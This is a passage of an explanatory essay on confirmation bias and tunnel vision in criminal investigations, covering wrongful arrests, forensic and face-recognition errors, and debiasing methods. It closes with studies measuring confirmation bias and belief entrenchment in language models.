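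Bayes' rule shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 1,000, and the file contains an eyewitness identification, a partial DNA match and a blurred fingerprint, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If their errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 1,000 and the odds of guilt become even. If the two laboratory results merely repeat the identification, the combined ratio stays at 10 and the odds are 1 to 100.

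Real cases often lie in between. Suppose a fingerprint examiner who knows nothing about the case would report a match for 90 percent of guilty suspects and 9 percent of innocent ones, which gives the ratio of 10. If she has heard that a witness identified the suspect, she reports a match for 96 percent of the guilty and 60 percent of the innocent, and her ratio falls to 1.6. The table assumes the same happens to the DNA analyst.

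| The two laboratory results | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the identification | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 50% |
| Partly influenced by it | 10 × 1.6 × 1.6 ≈ 26 | 2.5% |
| Merely repeat it | 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 | 1% |

The file looks the same in all three cases. A juror who takes it at face value will think there is a 50 percent chance that the suspect is guilty, when the true chance may be 1 percent.

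Knowing about the rest of the case may even make the examiner right more often. In *A Biased Opinion*, a correct DNA result improved accuracy when participants were struggling with the fingerprints. But the jury will hear about the DNA from someone else, and it needs her to contribute something new.

In the affidavit for Mayfield's arrest, agents called the match a "100% identification" by Green, which Wieners and Massey had verified. Massey knew Green's answer when he began, and Wieners had not done a complete examination of his own when the laboratory declared the match. Their agreement with Green was therefore much weaker evidence than three independent opinions would have been, but a judge reading the affidavit could have mistaken it for that.

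Twenty years later, in April 2024, a judge in the same Oregon county ruled, according to Dror, that prosecutors could not present evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner had known those conclusions beforehand.

### When a computer picks the face

Police can now start from a photograph of a face, as Green started from a fingerprint. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville, Florida, bought a car in a parking lot and then discovered it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face-recognition software, which flagged Jalil Richardson as an 85 percent match. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and that his time cards showed he was at work when the seller was in Jacksonville. He spent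 86 days in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The sheriff's office said it was wrong to assume that face recognition had been the deciding factor. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up, which investigators showed to the witness and his brother. In a lawsuit over another Florida arrest, the American Civil Liberties Union explains that such a line-up is poor corroboration because the software looks for people who resemble the offender, so even a false match will resemble him. The police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who resemble the match, and the match may well look the most like the offender.

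As an invented example, suppose a witness would pick the real offender out of a line-up 60 percent of the time, and an innocent man suspected for reasons unrelated to his looks 10 percent of the time. The identification then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If police found the innocent man through a facial recognition search, he probably resembles the offender, so the witness might pick him 40 percent of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.5. A second witness would add little, because the same resemblance could mislead both.

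Officers can also repeat the software's face comparison without noticing. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums, and software flagged Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*, the officer in charge seems to have checked the match mainly against her driver's licence photograph and social media accounts. More pictures of Lipps could confirm only that she resembled the woman on the video. Her bank records were a far better test, because they showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but nobody looked at them until her lawyer asked.

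The ACLU has counted at least 15 people whom police have arrested since 2019 after false face matches. Nobody knows how many correct arrests began the same way, so the count is little evidence of how often the software is wrong. But these cases show that police sometimes treat a lead as an identification.

### Prosecutors and the judge who signs the warrant

Even a correct face match can support a false theory. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes the case of Nick, a supermarket assistant manager whose full name it withholds. Someone else had taken his photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a child. Face recognition led police to him, and they assumed he had sent the messages.

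A judge signed the arrest warrant, and prosecutors pursued the charges despite large gaps in the evidence. Nick spent a night in jail, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of whom was seven months old. The case cost the family $45,000 before the charges were dropped.

To test such a theory, a prosecutor would need to know what police had not checked, such as who controlled the account that sent the messages. She would also need to know who told what to whom, and in what order, to judge whether the items in the file were independent. A file that police have built around one suspect is unlikely to contain this information.

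It is hard to say how often prosecutors adopt a mistaken theory without testing it. In 2017 the Innocence Project found that research on cognitive bias among prosecutors and defence lawyers was "particularly sparse". Dror suggests that prosecutors also pass bias back to experts by asking them to reconsider their conclusions or reword their reports to strengthen a case. He adds that defence lawyers may do the same with their own experts, but cites no study of how often either happens.

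In the Mayfield case, at least one government lawyer had doubts. A deputy chief in the Justice Department's counterterrorism section worried that the government could not show that Mayfield would ignore a subpoena, which it needed to do to detain him as a witness. But he thought it was a close enough call to let the judge decide. The judge knew less than the deputy chief about the weaknesses in the case and had to rely on the affidavits. The Office of the Inspector General found that the affidavits' ambiguous account of the meeting in Madrid had apparently led the judge to believe that the Spanish now agreed with the FBI. The Spanish had agreed only to re-examine the print. The arrest affidavit also contained an unfounded inference that Mayfield might have false travel documents.

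Some courts have begun to require more than a face recognition match to justify an arrest. In Kentucky, Alain Vizcay Osorio sued a detective, alleging that the detective arrested him for check fraud based on face recognition alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". That rule might have protected Osorio, but it is less clear that it would have protected Richardson, because police could have cited the line-up as corroboration.

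### How appeal courts weigh mistakes

An appeal court usually asks whether the trial was fair and lawful, and leaves the question of guilt to the jury. But American courts also apply harmless-error rules, which can let a conviction stand if a mistake at trial made no difference to the verdict. In *Chapman v. California* (1967), the Supreme Court ruled that for most violations of constitutional rights, the prosecution must prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), it extended the rule to coerced confessions, although it found that the error in that case was not harmless.

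Without harmless-error rules, a trivial slip in a long and complicated trial could force victims and witnesses to go through everything again, even when the defendant is plainly guilty. But judges have to decide how much a mistake mattered by looking at the rest of the evidence, and the stronger the case appears, the easier it is to call the mistake harmless. Findley and Scott argue that this lets tunnel vision continue on appeal, where the conviction itself can make the defendant's guilt seem to have been obvious all along.

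The bias snowball makes the judges' task even harder. Suppose a court decides that the jury should not have heard a confession, which had a likelihood ratio of 10, and then considers the remaining evidence, an eyewitness and a laboratory report. If each also appears to have a ratio of 10, together they seem to multiply the odds of guilt by 100, and the court may conclude that the jury would have convicted anyway. But if the witness and the analyst were both repeating the confession, their evidence should not change the odds at all.

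The judges could notice this only if they knew that the witness and the analyst had heard about the confession before giving their evidence. Many witnesses in Hasel and Kassin's experiment changed their minds after hearing about a confession, but a trial transcript might record only a witness's final identification.

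## What keeps human investigators open to other explanations

Appeals come years after an investigation, so most remedies for tunnel vision are meant to change how detectives and examiners work from the start. By January 2020, researchers had published at least 30 studies of how people weigh the evidence in a whole criminal case. Only six described or tested a remedy, with mixed results. Four of the six involved police, but only two, both Dutch, examined real investigations. Neither could show whether police had accused fewer innocent people.

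Newer reviews have not filled that gap. *A General Model of Cognitive Bias in Human Judgment*, by Neal, Lienert and colleagues, reviewed research on bias among forensic mental health experts. According to Lenz and colleagues, it showed that warning people about confirmation bias is not enough and that asking them why their judgment might be wrong works better. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* covers a related problem, unconscious bias about social groups. Only two of the studies it reviewed (5.3 percent) showed strong effects in realistic, high-stakes settings.

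### Warnings and training

Warnings about bias probably fail partly because people think they apply to somebody else. Maegherman (2023) describes a survey in which most forensic examiners agreed that bias was a problem in forensic science. Fewer saw it in their own discipline, and only a small minority thought it might affect their own work. She adds that training against bias generally has limited effects, which fade over time.

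The largest field test concerns street policing, not detective work. *A Cognitive View of Policing* reports a randomised trial with 2,070 Chicago police officers, one group of whom learned to consider different ways of interpreting the situations they met. In laboratory assessments, the trained officers considered a wider range of evidence and thought of more explanations for people's actions. The paper also reports that the training reduced the use of force and discretionary arrests.

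Simonsohn (2025), in *Arresting Flexibility*, compared these results with the plan the researchers had registered in advance and argued that the findings are not really statistically significant. The trial had about 40 outcome measures, so about two would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the training did nothing. The trial is therefore better evidence that officers learned to do the exercise than that they policed differently afterwards.

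### Controlling what people know

Dror's experiments suggest a different approach, which is to accept that examiners are open to influence and keep the influence away from them. In linear sequential unmasking, which he and his colleagues set out in 2015, examiners record their judgment of the evidence before they see information that could sway it. For a fingerprint, the procedure works like this:

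1. The examiner sees only the print from the crime scene. She marks its features and notes how clear they are and how confident she is.
2. She receives the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. She may go back and change her first notes, but only within limits, and she has to record each change.

If the examiners in the Madrid case had recorded what they saw at each stage, a reviewer could have told which features they had found independently and which they had taken from Mayfield's print. The FBI laboratory later required examiners to document a crime-scene print before comparing it with a suspect's.

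This matters because examiners often change their minds about features. In a 2015 study, Bradford Ulery and colleagues had examiners mark features on a print before and after seeing the one they would compare it with. When examiners declared a match, they had added or removed features about 90 percent of the time. Some of these changes were surely right, since a second look can reveal a real detail. The procedure also would not have removed the main difficulty in Madrid, which was that Mayfield's print resembled the one on the bag.

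The original procedure only suits evidence that an examiner compares with something else. In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka proposed an expanded version for other judgments, such as those of an officer at a crime scene. The officer first looks at the evidence without other information and writes down her impression. She then receives the other information in an order based on how objective it is, how relevant it is to her task and how strongly it could bias her. At the scene of a sudden death, for example, she would describe the body's position and the state of the room before hearing that a detective suspects suicide.

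Putting information in a better order does not always help. In an experiment on predicting whether an offender would commit another crime, irrelevant information about the case biased participants' assessments just as much when they received it after using a standard risk assessment tool as when they received it before. Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride objected to using irrelevant information to test sequencing. They have a point, because sequencing is meant for information that an examiner will eventually need, and she should not receive irrelevant information at all.

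A laboratory can appoint a case manager to decide what information each examiner needs. The manager reads the whole file, talks to the detectives and passes on only that information. The Mayfield case would have been hard for such a manager, because some of the biasing information, such as the first examiner's conclusion, came from inside the laboratory. The job also takes up a skilled person's time, which is harder for a small laboratory to spare. Experiments give good reason to think that withholding context prevents some errors, but they do not measure how much case managers reduce errors in real laboratories.

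Police can also use blind line-ups, in which the officer in charge does not know which person is the suspect. She therefore cannot lean forward when the witness hesitates over the suspect's photograph, or say "take your time" when he picks someone else's. In a 2009 experiment with students, Sarah Greathouse and Margaret Bull Kovera found that blind administration doubled the likelihood ratio of a suspect identification, which is how much more likely witnesses are to pick the suspect if he is guilty than if he is innocent.

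A 2006 pilot programme in three Illinois police departments seemed to be evidence against blind administration. With blind administrators, witnesses identified suspects less often and picked more fillers, the people in the line-up known to be innocent. But the blind administrators also showed the photographs one at a time, while the others showed them all together, so blinding alone may not have caused the difference. The result would also be expected if officers who knew who the suspect was had been steering witnesses away from the fillers. Since nobody knew which suspects were guilty, the pilot could not show whether the lost identifications were correct.

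Blind line-ups require fairly few resources. A small police force may not have an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is, but it can put each photograph in a folder and shuffle the folders, so that the officer running the line-up cannot see which photograph the witness is looking at. In 2017 the US Department of Justice recommended that its own agencies use blind procedures or an equivalent.

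### Considering the opposite

As Charman pointed out, nobody can reasonably hide the details of a case from the detective who runs it. Remedies for her bias therefore have to change how she reasons about what she knows.

Fahsing, Rachlew and May (2023) argue in *Have you considered the opposite?* that the law tells police officers to presume innocence but gives them no method for doing so, and that without one they may easily forget the principle. In an experiment with 100 sworn officers, they gave one group guidance to consider the opposite and gave a control group no further instructions. They counted the alternative hypotheses that the officers came up with, and report that the guidance had a promising effect.

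That outcome is very close to what the officers were told to do. Officers told to think of other explanations may write more of them down without becoming more willing to drop their first one. In O'Brien's experiments, arguing that the suspect could be innocent reduced bias, but naming additional suspects did not. A test of whether considering the opposite helps investigations would have to measure which inquiries officers order next, and whether they clear innocent suspects more often without also clearing more guilty ones.

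### Setting hypotheses side by side

Richards Heuer, an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency, developed a more structured method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. As Maegherman explains, the analyst lists the hypotheses and the evidence, and marks in a table whether each item of evidence is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. The analyst removes items that do not help to tell the hypotheses apart, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

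A Dutch case shows how this works. In June 2000, a man attacked two children in a park in Schiedam. One died, and the other survived by playing dead. Police soon focused on Kees B, who had made sexual advances to another boy in the same park. He confessed, and a court convicted him. Years later another man confessed, and DNA confirmed that he was the murderer. The facts in the table come from Lenz and colleagues' account, but the marks are only an illustration.

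| Evidence | Kees B did it | Another man did it |
|---|---|---|
| The surviving child's description did not match Kees B | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Travel records showed that Kees B could not have arrived in time | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Kees B confessed | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Kees B had approached another boy in the park | Consistent | Consistent |

Two items count against Kees B's guilt and one counts against the alternative, that another man did it, so the method favors the alternative. The method also stops an investigator from treating a large amount of evidence as a strong case, because twenty more items like the last one would not change the result.

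But the last row also shows a weakness, because evidence can be consistent with two hypotheses and still be far more probable under one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the men who attack children in a park have approached a child there before, and that one innocent man in a thousand has. The likelihood ratio is 500, yet an analyst following the table strictly would discard this evidence. It would not be enough to convict anyone, because almost all local men are innocent, but it is still informative. Counting the marks also gives the travel records the same weight as the frightened child's description, which is much more likely to be wrong.

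Dhami et al. (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a task where the researchers knew how probable each answer was. The trained analysts did not follow all the steps. The study found mixed evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, and signs that it could make judgments less consistent and less accurate. According to Maegherman, Dhami and colleagues also criticised the method as vague.

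Results from a legal setting are no more encouraging. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students information about either the method or biases in general. The students read a case with a main suspect and could ask six questions from a list of 24. Those explicitly instructed to use the method did not seem to follow its steps. Lenz and colleagues add that the case had not made participants biased, so there was no bias for the method to correct.

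Simpler tools have done somewhat better, perhaps because people who would skip half of an eight-step procedure can still complete a shorter one. Rassin (2018) had participants use a sheet of paper to rate how well each piece of evidence fitted the main scenario and an alternative. They showed less confirmation bias than participants who only read about the alternative. In a separate study with students, a checklist for evaluating evidence also seemed to improve reasoning.

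A later study with police officers did not repeat that success. Niccolson and Rassin (2024), in *The effect of confession evidence on conviction*, gave 230 Dutch officers one of three versions of a case. All three contained strong evidence against the main suspect, and two added a confession. In one of the versions with a confession, officers also had to consider how well each item of evidence fitted both the main scenario and one in which somebody else was guilty before deciding whether to convict. This did not reduce convictions, but the confession had not increased them either, so there was again no measurable bias for the remedy to remove.

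### Comparing whole scenarios

A table splits a case into separate items, but detectives and judges tend to think in stories. The scenario approach, which Peter van Koppen and Anne Ruth Mackor have described in detail, makes use of this tendency. Investigators use the evidence to build several scenarios, each a chronological account of what happened and why, and ask which one best explains the evidence.

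Investigators can also use a scenario to predict what they should find. If the suspect touched the victim in several places, there should probably be traces of his DNA, and a failure to find any counts against the scenario. When evidence doesn't fit, investigators can reject the scenario or adapt it. Adapting it leaves room for tunnel vision, because a scenario that is changed to fit every unexpected finding has not really been tested. The detectives in the Morin case adapted theirs when they settled on a later time for the Jessops' return.

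The Dutch judges Maegherman questioned understood that considering alternatives protects against confirmation bias. But their answers suggested that they mainly tried to verify the main scenario or refute the alternative, which is another way of confirming the main one. An alternative can also affect verdicts simply because somebody argues for it. In an experiment she cites, participants returned fewer guilty verdicts when the defence named another possible culprit than when it only attacked the prosecution's evidence.

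After the Schiedam case, Dutch police began using a version called the Scenario Reconstruction Method. The Netherlands Police Academy commissioned a practical guide to thinking in scenarios. Investigators ask what happened before they ask who did it. They treat people connected with the events as "persons of interest", without tying any of them to a theory of guilt. Then they choose what to investigate next by looking for evidence that would be present in one scenario and absent in another.

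Lenz and colleagues tested two parts of this method with 293 current and future German police officers. The officers read a case based on the Schiedam murder, with Kees B's name changed. Half named the person they thought was guilty and listed the evidence against that person, while the other half outlined two possible scenarios. All of them then learned when the suspect had clocked out of work, which left him at most seven minutes to find the children, lead them into the bushes, commit the crime and escape. Half of each group listed ways the new evidence supported their first analysis, and the rest listed ways it contradicted that analysis.

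Neither instruction changed how guilty the officers thought he was. The four groups gave average ratings between 42 and 45 on a scale from 0 to 100. The data were about six times as likely if the instructions made no difference as if the focus on scenarios mattered.

The instructions did affect what officers wanted to do next. Those who had outlined scenarios proposed more inquiries aimed at the evidence and fewer aimed at a particular suspect, while those who had looked for contradictions proposed more that could prove a theory wrong. Each instruction also seemed to encourage the behaviour requested in the other, which suggests that officers were doing more than repeating what the researchers had told them.

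Two things weaken this result. The proposals were hard to sort into types, and two coders agreed on only a little over half of them. When Lenz and colleagues looked only at the 237 officers who had clearly followed both instructions, most of the effects shrank and were no longer distinguishable from zero, even though one would expect effective instructions to work best on the people who followed them.

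The null result for guilt is not conclusive either. Among the 159 officers whose first answers clearly named a suspect, more chose the surviving child than Kees B, so the case file apparently failed to create the intended bias. The main suspect was also innocent in every version, so a technique that made officers doubt everyone would have looked like an improvement, even if it led them to drop a guilty suspect just as readily. A fairer test would use one file in which the obvious suspect is guilty and another in which he is innocent.

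In an exploratory analysis, officers with experience of the criminal investigation office, which handles serious crimes, rated the innocent suspect about nine points guiltier than other officers did. The study did not test the whole Scenario Reconstruction Method, and Lenz and colleagues call for randomised trials of it. Until someone runs them, there is little basis for saying that the method prevents wrongful accusations in practice.

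### Bringing in an outsider

When a detective cannot see the flaws in her theory, her colleagues may miss them too, because they have usually heard the same briefings. Teams tend to settle on one interpretation, and members then find it harder to question the assumptions behind it. People also keep their doubts to themselves. In an American survey described by Maegherman, one third of jurors in felony cases would have decided differently on their own.

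Dutch police introduced "critical review" in 2006 to counter tunnel vision. In *Focus in de opsporing*, Liedenbaum, de Poot and colleagues trace the wider reforms to a 2005 report on the Schiedam case that exposed many weaknesses in the work of police and prosecutors. In a critical review, an investigator from outside the team checks whether the evidence adequately supports the team's theories and decisions. The reviewer also checks whether the team has pursued other lines of inquiry and had good reasons for the theories it rejected.

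Salet and Terpstra (2013), in *Tegenspraak bij de politie*, analysed 26 of these reviews and interviewed police representatives. They found that reviewers who work closely with the team learn more about the case and are easier to trust, but may come to share the team's view. Keeping their distance protects their independence, but they may then know too little to say anything useful. Some reviewers responded by behaving like supervisors, some by arguing against the team's theory and others by concentrating on procedure. Some wanted to be detectives themselves, or did not want to fall out with their colleagues.

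The reviews had concrete but usually limited effects on investigations. Salet and Terpstra recommended continuing them even though they take up scarce police resources. According to Lenz and colleagues, later research by Salet found that much depends on whether the team's leader is open to criticism.

The study can show that review seldom transforms an investigation, but not whether review catches the few that need transforming, because nobody knows which of the 26 cases those were. Even a perfect reviewer might have had small effects. If 95 percent of the teams already had the right theory, the reviewer would have had reason to overturn the theory in only one or two cases, and would have left the others much as they were.

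Jelle Groenendaal and Ira Helsloot interviewed Dutch investigators about the reforms. The investigators said that the reviewers generally gave sound advice but did not fundamentally change the course of a case. The investigators were more aware of tunnel vision than before, but they could not say whether the reforms had led to more correct convictions or fewer wrongful ones. Groenendaal and Helsloot also describe an unresolved conflict between the aims of convicting more offenders and taking more care not to convict the innocent.

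Someone brought in to review a case can quickly lose an outsider's perspective. In 2007, José Kerstholt and Aletta Eikelboom asked crime analysts to take a fresh look at a realistic case. Those who knew the investigating team's working theory were influenced by it, and analysts with about seven years' experience were no less influenced than those with seven months'. Following the logic of sequential unmasking, police could give reviewers the evidence and ask for their own account of it before telling them what the team believes. The Dutch studies do not show how often reviews begin that way.

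A checklist may also help reviewers. In a 2008 study, investigators who used a review tool covering areas such as crime scene management and house-to-house inquiries wrote better reviews of a closed murder case than those without it. The researchers noted that the tool might have worked only by slowing people down. If so, a simpler way to slow them down could have worked as well.

### Legal duties

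The remedies so far depend on police wanting to use them. In England and Wales, however, investigators have a legal duty to pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, whether these point towards or away from the suspect. The duty comes from a code of practice under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, which also requires them to record and keep relevant material. The prosecution must disclose anything that might reasonably undermine its case or help the defence.

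The duties to investigate and to disclose support each other. A detective who never looks for exculpatory evidence has little to disclose, and finding it doesn't help the suspect if the detective can withhold it. But what counts as a reasonable line of inquiry depends on the circumstances, and the investigator usually decides. A detective who is sure of her suspect may think it unreasonable to check someone else, even though the code exists to guard against that certainty.

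The duty has not prevented serious failures. In December 2017, the trial of Liam Allan, a student accused of rape, collapsed after his barrister obtained messages from the complainant's phone that undermined the case. The police had held the messages throughout the almost two years he spent on bail. Earlier that year, official inspectors had reported that police were routinely bad at listing material they did not plan to use in court, and rarely drew prosecutors' attention to items that might help the defence. The inspection could not show how investigations would have gone without the duty.

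A police officer who breaks the English code cannot be prosecuted or sued for that alone. In Canada, however, suspects can sue the police for negligent investigation under *Hill v. Hamilton-Wentworth Regional Police Services Board*, a 2007 Supreme Court decision. Jason Hill had spent more than 20 months in jail for a robbery he did not commit. He was Indigenous, and police had put his photograph in a line-up with those of 11 white men. Similar robberies had occurred while he was in custody.

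The court held by six votes to three that police owe a duty of care to the people they investigate. An officer has to act as a reasonable officer would in the same circumstances, so a mistake is not negligent just because it turned out badly. Hill lost under this standard because the majority concluded that the police had met the standards of 1995, when there were no uniform rules for photo line-ups. A suspect may therefore have no claim if the bad practice was common among police at the time.

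The dissenting judges feared that the threat of lawsuits would make officers too cautious to investigate crime properly, but the majority saw no good evidence of this. There is no clear evidence that the threat helps either, because counting successful claims would not show how many detectives had looked harder for other explanations. The legal scholar John Epp had argued in 1997, ten years before the ruling, that sanctions were unlikely to prevent wrongful convictions. He thought that treating failed investigations as police misconduct overlooked their psychological and organisational causes, and he preferred a legislated code like the English one, along with better training and supervision.

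The law can also require people to explain their decisions. Maegherman reviews research suggesting that this works best when people know beforehand that they will have to explain. If they are asked only after deciding, they tend to justify themselves. What they have to explain also matters. German judges must address facts that point to a version of events they rejected, while Dutch judges need only list evidence on which their decision could reasonably rest.

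Maegherman and colleagues compared these rules in an experiment. Participants read a mock case and had to explain their verdict. Different groups received different instructions, including one set based on the Dutch code and one based on the German code. Participants received the instructions before reading the case and expected a panel of professional judges to review their decision. Those following the German rules cited significantly more exonerating evidence than those following the Dutch rules, but the two groups convicted at similar rates.

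## Whether language models seek confirmation

Detectives cling to a first suspect partly for reasons that don't apply to a language model, such as pressure from a superintendent or a promise to the victim's family. But people also show confirmation bias in Wason's number task, where they have no stake in the answer, so the term need not imply a motive. In a language model, it can describe behaviour that researchers can measure, such as mostly choosing tests that fit its current guess, or stating probabilities that drift towards its initial guess. Neither pattern shows that the model wants to be right, or that it holds beliefs the way people do.

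### Eighty games with hidden rules

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of Wason's task. For up to 45 turns, the model alternated between guessing the hidden rule and testing a new triplet, without being told whether its guesses were right. The 80 test games used 16 rules with five starting triplets each. Every starting triplet fitted several possible rules. For example, 89, 67 and 2 are all prime and all positive, and they never increase.

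The researchers tested eight models in eleven settings. Three of the models were different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which they ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They divided the number of tests that contradicted the model's current guess by the number that fitted it, so a ratio of 0.2 means one contradicting test for every five fitting ones. In Wason's original study, people whose first announced rule was correct averaged 1.79, and the others averaged 0.24.

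| Model (the numbers give its size in billions of parameters) | Games solved without reasoning | Ratio without reasoning | Games solved with reasoning | Ratio with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21% | 0.37 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | – | – | 35% | 0.32 |
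| QwQ-32B | – | – | 50% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 73% | 0.66 |

Every setting produced more fitting tests than contradicting ones. Settings with higher ratios had more solved games, both among those with reasoning and among those without.

A low ratio is not always a fault, because a test that fits a guess can still refute it, as Klayman and Ha pointed out. Jhaveri and colleagues kept Wason's measure because their hidden rules were generally broad, but some, such as "all prime", were narrow. Mistakes can also raise the ratio. One model that had guessed "all numbers are prime" tested 2, 4 and 35. It may have been trying to contradict its guess, or it may have wrongly thought all three numbers were prime.

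### Why reasoning mode helped

All three Qwen3 models succeeded more often in reasoning mode, but their ratios fell, so the improvement can't have come from trying harder to disprove their own hypotheses. Jhaveri and colleagues did not test what caused it, but their figures give some indication of the cause.

Without reasoning, the three models solved 49 of their 240 games. In 33 of those, the very first guess was right, before any test, so only 16 solutions came after testing. With reasoning they solved 77 games, 29 of them at the first guess, which leaves 48. The models therefore found three times as many rules after testing, although their tests were more one-sided. (GPT-4o solved nine games, all at the first guess, so its tests never led it to a rule it had not already named.)

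The most likely explanation is that the reasoning models drew better conclusions from the answers they got. If a model guesses "all prime" and the rule is "never increasing", testing 2, 3 and 5 gets a "no" even though the numbers fit the guess. A model can learn a lot from that "no" by working out which other rules would explain it. But the reasoning models may also just have tried a greater variety of guesses, which could have helped because the study counted a game as solved if the model stated the right rule at any turn, even if it later abandoned it.

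### Two instructions from studies of people

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two instructions that had helped people with Wason's task. "Think-in-Opposites" tells the model to pick one feature of the example, imagine a triplet that is opposite in that respect, and test it. "Dual-Goal" asks for two rules, one for triplets called DAX and one for triplets called MED, which are those that break the DAX rule. The answer to each test is "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no", so a triplet that breaks the DAX rule is an example of MED and, at least to a person, no longer feels like a failure.

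The study's headline result is that such instructions raised average success from 42 to 56 percent, but this covers only the six settings with reasoning. In those settings, Think-in-Opposites raised success to 55 percent and Dual-Goal raised it to 57. In the five settings without reasoning, Think-in-Opposites raised success from 19 to 25 percent, but Dual-Goal lowered it to 13. Across all eleven settings, the average rose from 32 to 39 percent.

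This is still better evidence than the police experiment on considering the opposite, because the number task has a right answer and the reasoning models found it more often. The police experiment counted only how many alternative hypotheses officers produced.

It is less certain that the instructions worked by making the models contradict themselves more. In a further check, the researchers gave three reasoning models a list of candidate rules, told them all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-14B's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but the model solved 79 percent of the games with or without it. Jhaveri and colleagues think this version was too easy for a better strategy to matter much.

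### Training the habit into a model

An instruction helps only if someone includes it, so the researchers fine-tuned two models, training them further on chosen examples. They recorded the tests that Qwen3 models proposed when given the Think-in-Opposites instruction, then trained the two models to propose the same tests without it.

After training on its own recorded tests, Qwen3-32B solved 64 percent of games, up from 41 percent, on rules that did not appear in its training. Qwen3-8B rose from 21 to 35 percent after training on its own tests, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance, and to 59 percent after training on the larger model's tests.

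Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the larger model's ordinary tests, without any instruction, also raised it to 44 percent but did not significantly change its ratio. So some of the benefit of fine-tuning seems to come from imitating a more capable model.

The habit carried over only partly to other tasks. In one, the model had to work out which objects switch on a machine, and by what rule. The fine-tuned Qwen3-32B solved 77 percent of these puzzles, up from 57 percent before the training, but the original model solved 86 percent when given the instruction. Qwen3-8B barely improved. In competition mathematics, the smaller model gained instead. Given five more attempts after a wrong answer, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 60 percent of one set of problems, compared with 33 percent for the original. However, the researchers told the model each time it was wrong, and a detective can't get that feedback.

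### Predictable changes of mind

A model can also favour its first opinion without choosing any tests, by growing more confident in that opinion as it reasons. In a single case this is hard to tell from good reasoning, because the first opinion may be right. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for a pattern across many cases.

Their method uses a consequence of Bayes' rule: a rational reasoner's expected change in belief is zero. The detective in the earlier example was 90 percent sure of her suspect before a witness spoke. The witness had an 82 percent chance of incriminating him, which would raise her confidence to about 99 percent, and an 18 percent chance of clearing him, which would lower it to 50. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average 90 percent. Her confidence will probably rise a little, but the smaller chance of a larger fall cancels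 this out. If she expected to be more confident on average after hearing the witness, she should already be more confident.

To test models against this standard, He and colleagues recorded the probability a model expressed at one stage and how far it then moved, and fitted a straight line through many such pairs:

change in belief = slope × earlier belief + constant

The slope is the Martingale Score. Here is how it would come out for three imaginary reasoners answering the same four questions:

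| Belief at the start | Drifts towards its first opinion | No predictable drift | Retreats from its first opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 14% | 26% |
| 40% | 38% | 46% | 42% |
| 60% | 62% | 66% | 58% |
| 80% | 86% | 74% | 74% |
| Slope | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The first reasoner becomes surer of whatever it already leaned towards, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. The middle one changes its mind by more on average, but nobody could predict which way from its starting belief. (That alone does not make it rational, since its changes could be random.)

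He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The models forecast real events, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions.

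These slopes apply to each step of reasoning, so even small ones add up. If a model started at 80 percent and its belief drifted away from 50 percent at the average rate for contested opinions, it would reach about 90 percent after three steps without learning anything new. At the average rate for forecasts, it would reach 83 or 84 percent.

Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. The slope averaged 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 when the researchers told the models to stick to their first view. Having two copies of a model debate each other may work better for some questions, since the slope was not distinguishable from zero in any of the 18 debate settings for forecasts.

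In forecasting, predictions were less accurate when slopes were further from zero. At a slope of 0.04, the models did worse on average than someone who always answers "50 percent". This correlation remained after the researchers accounted for differences between models and instructions, but it does not establish cause, and they did not find it for the scientific papers.

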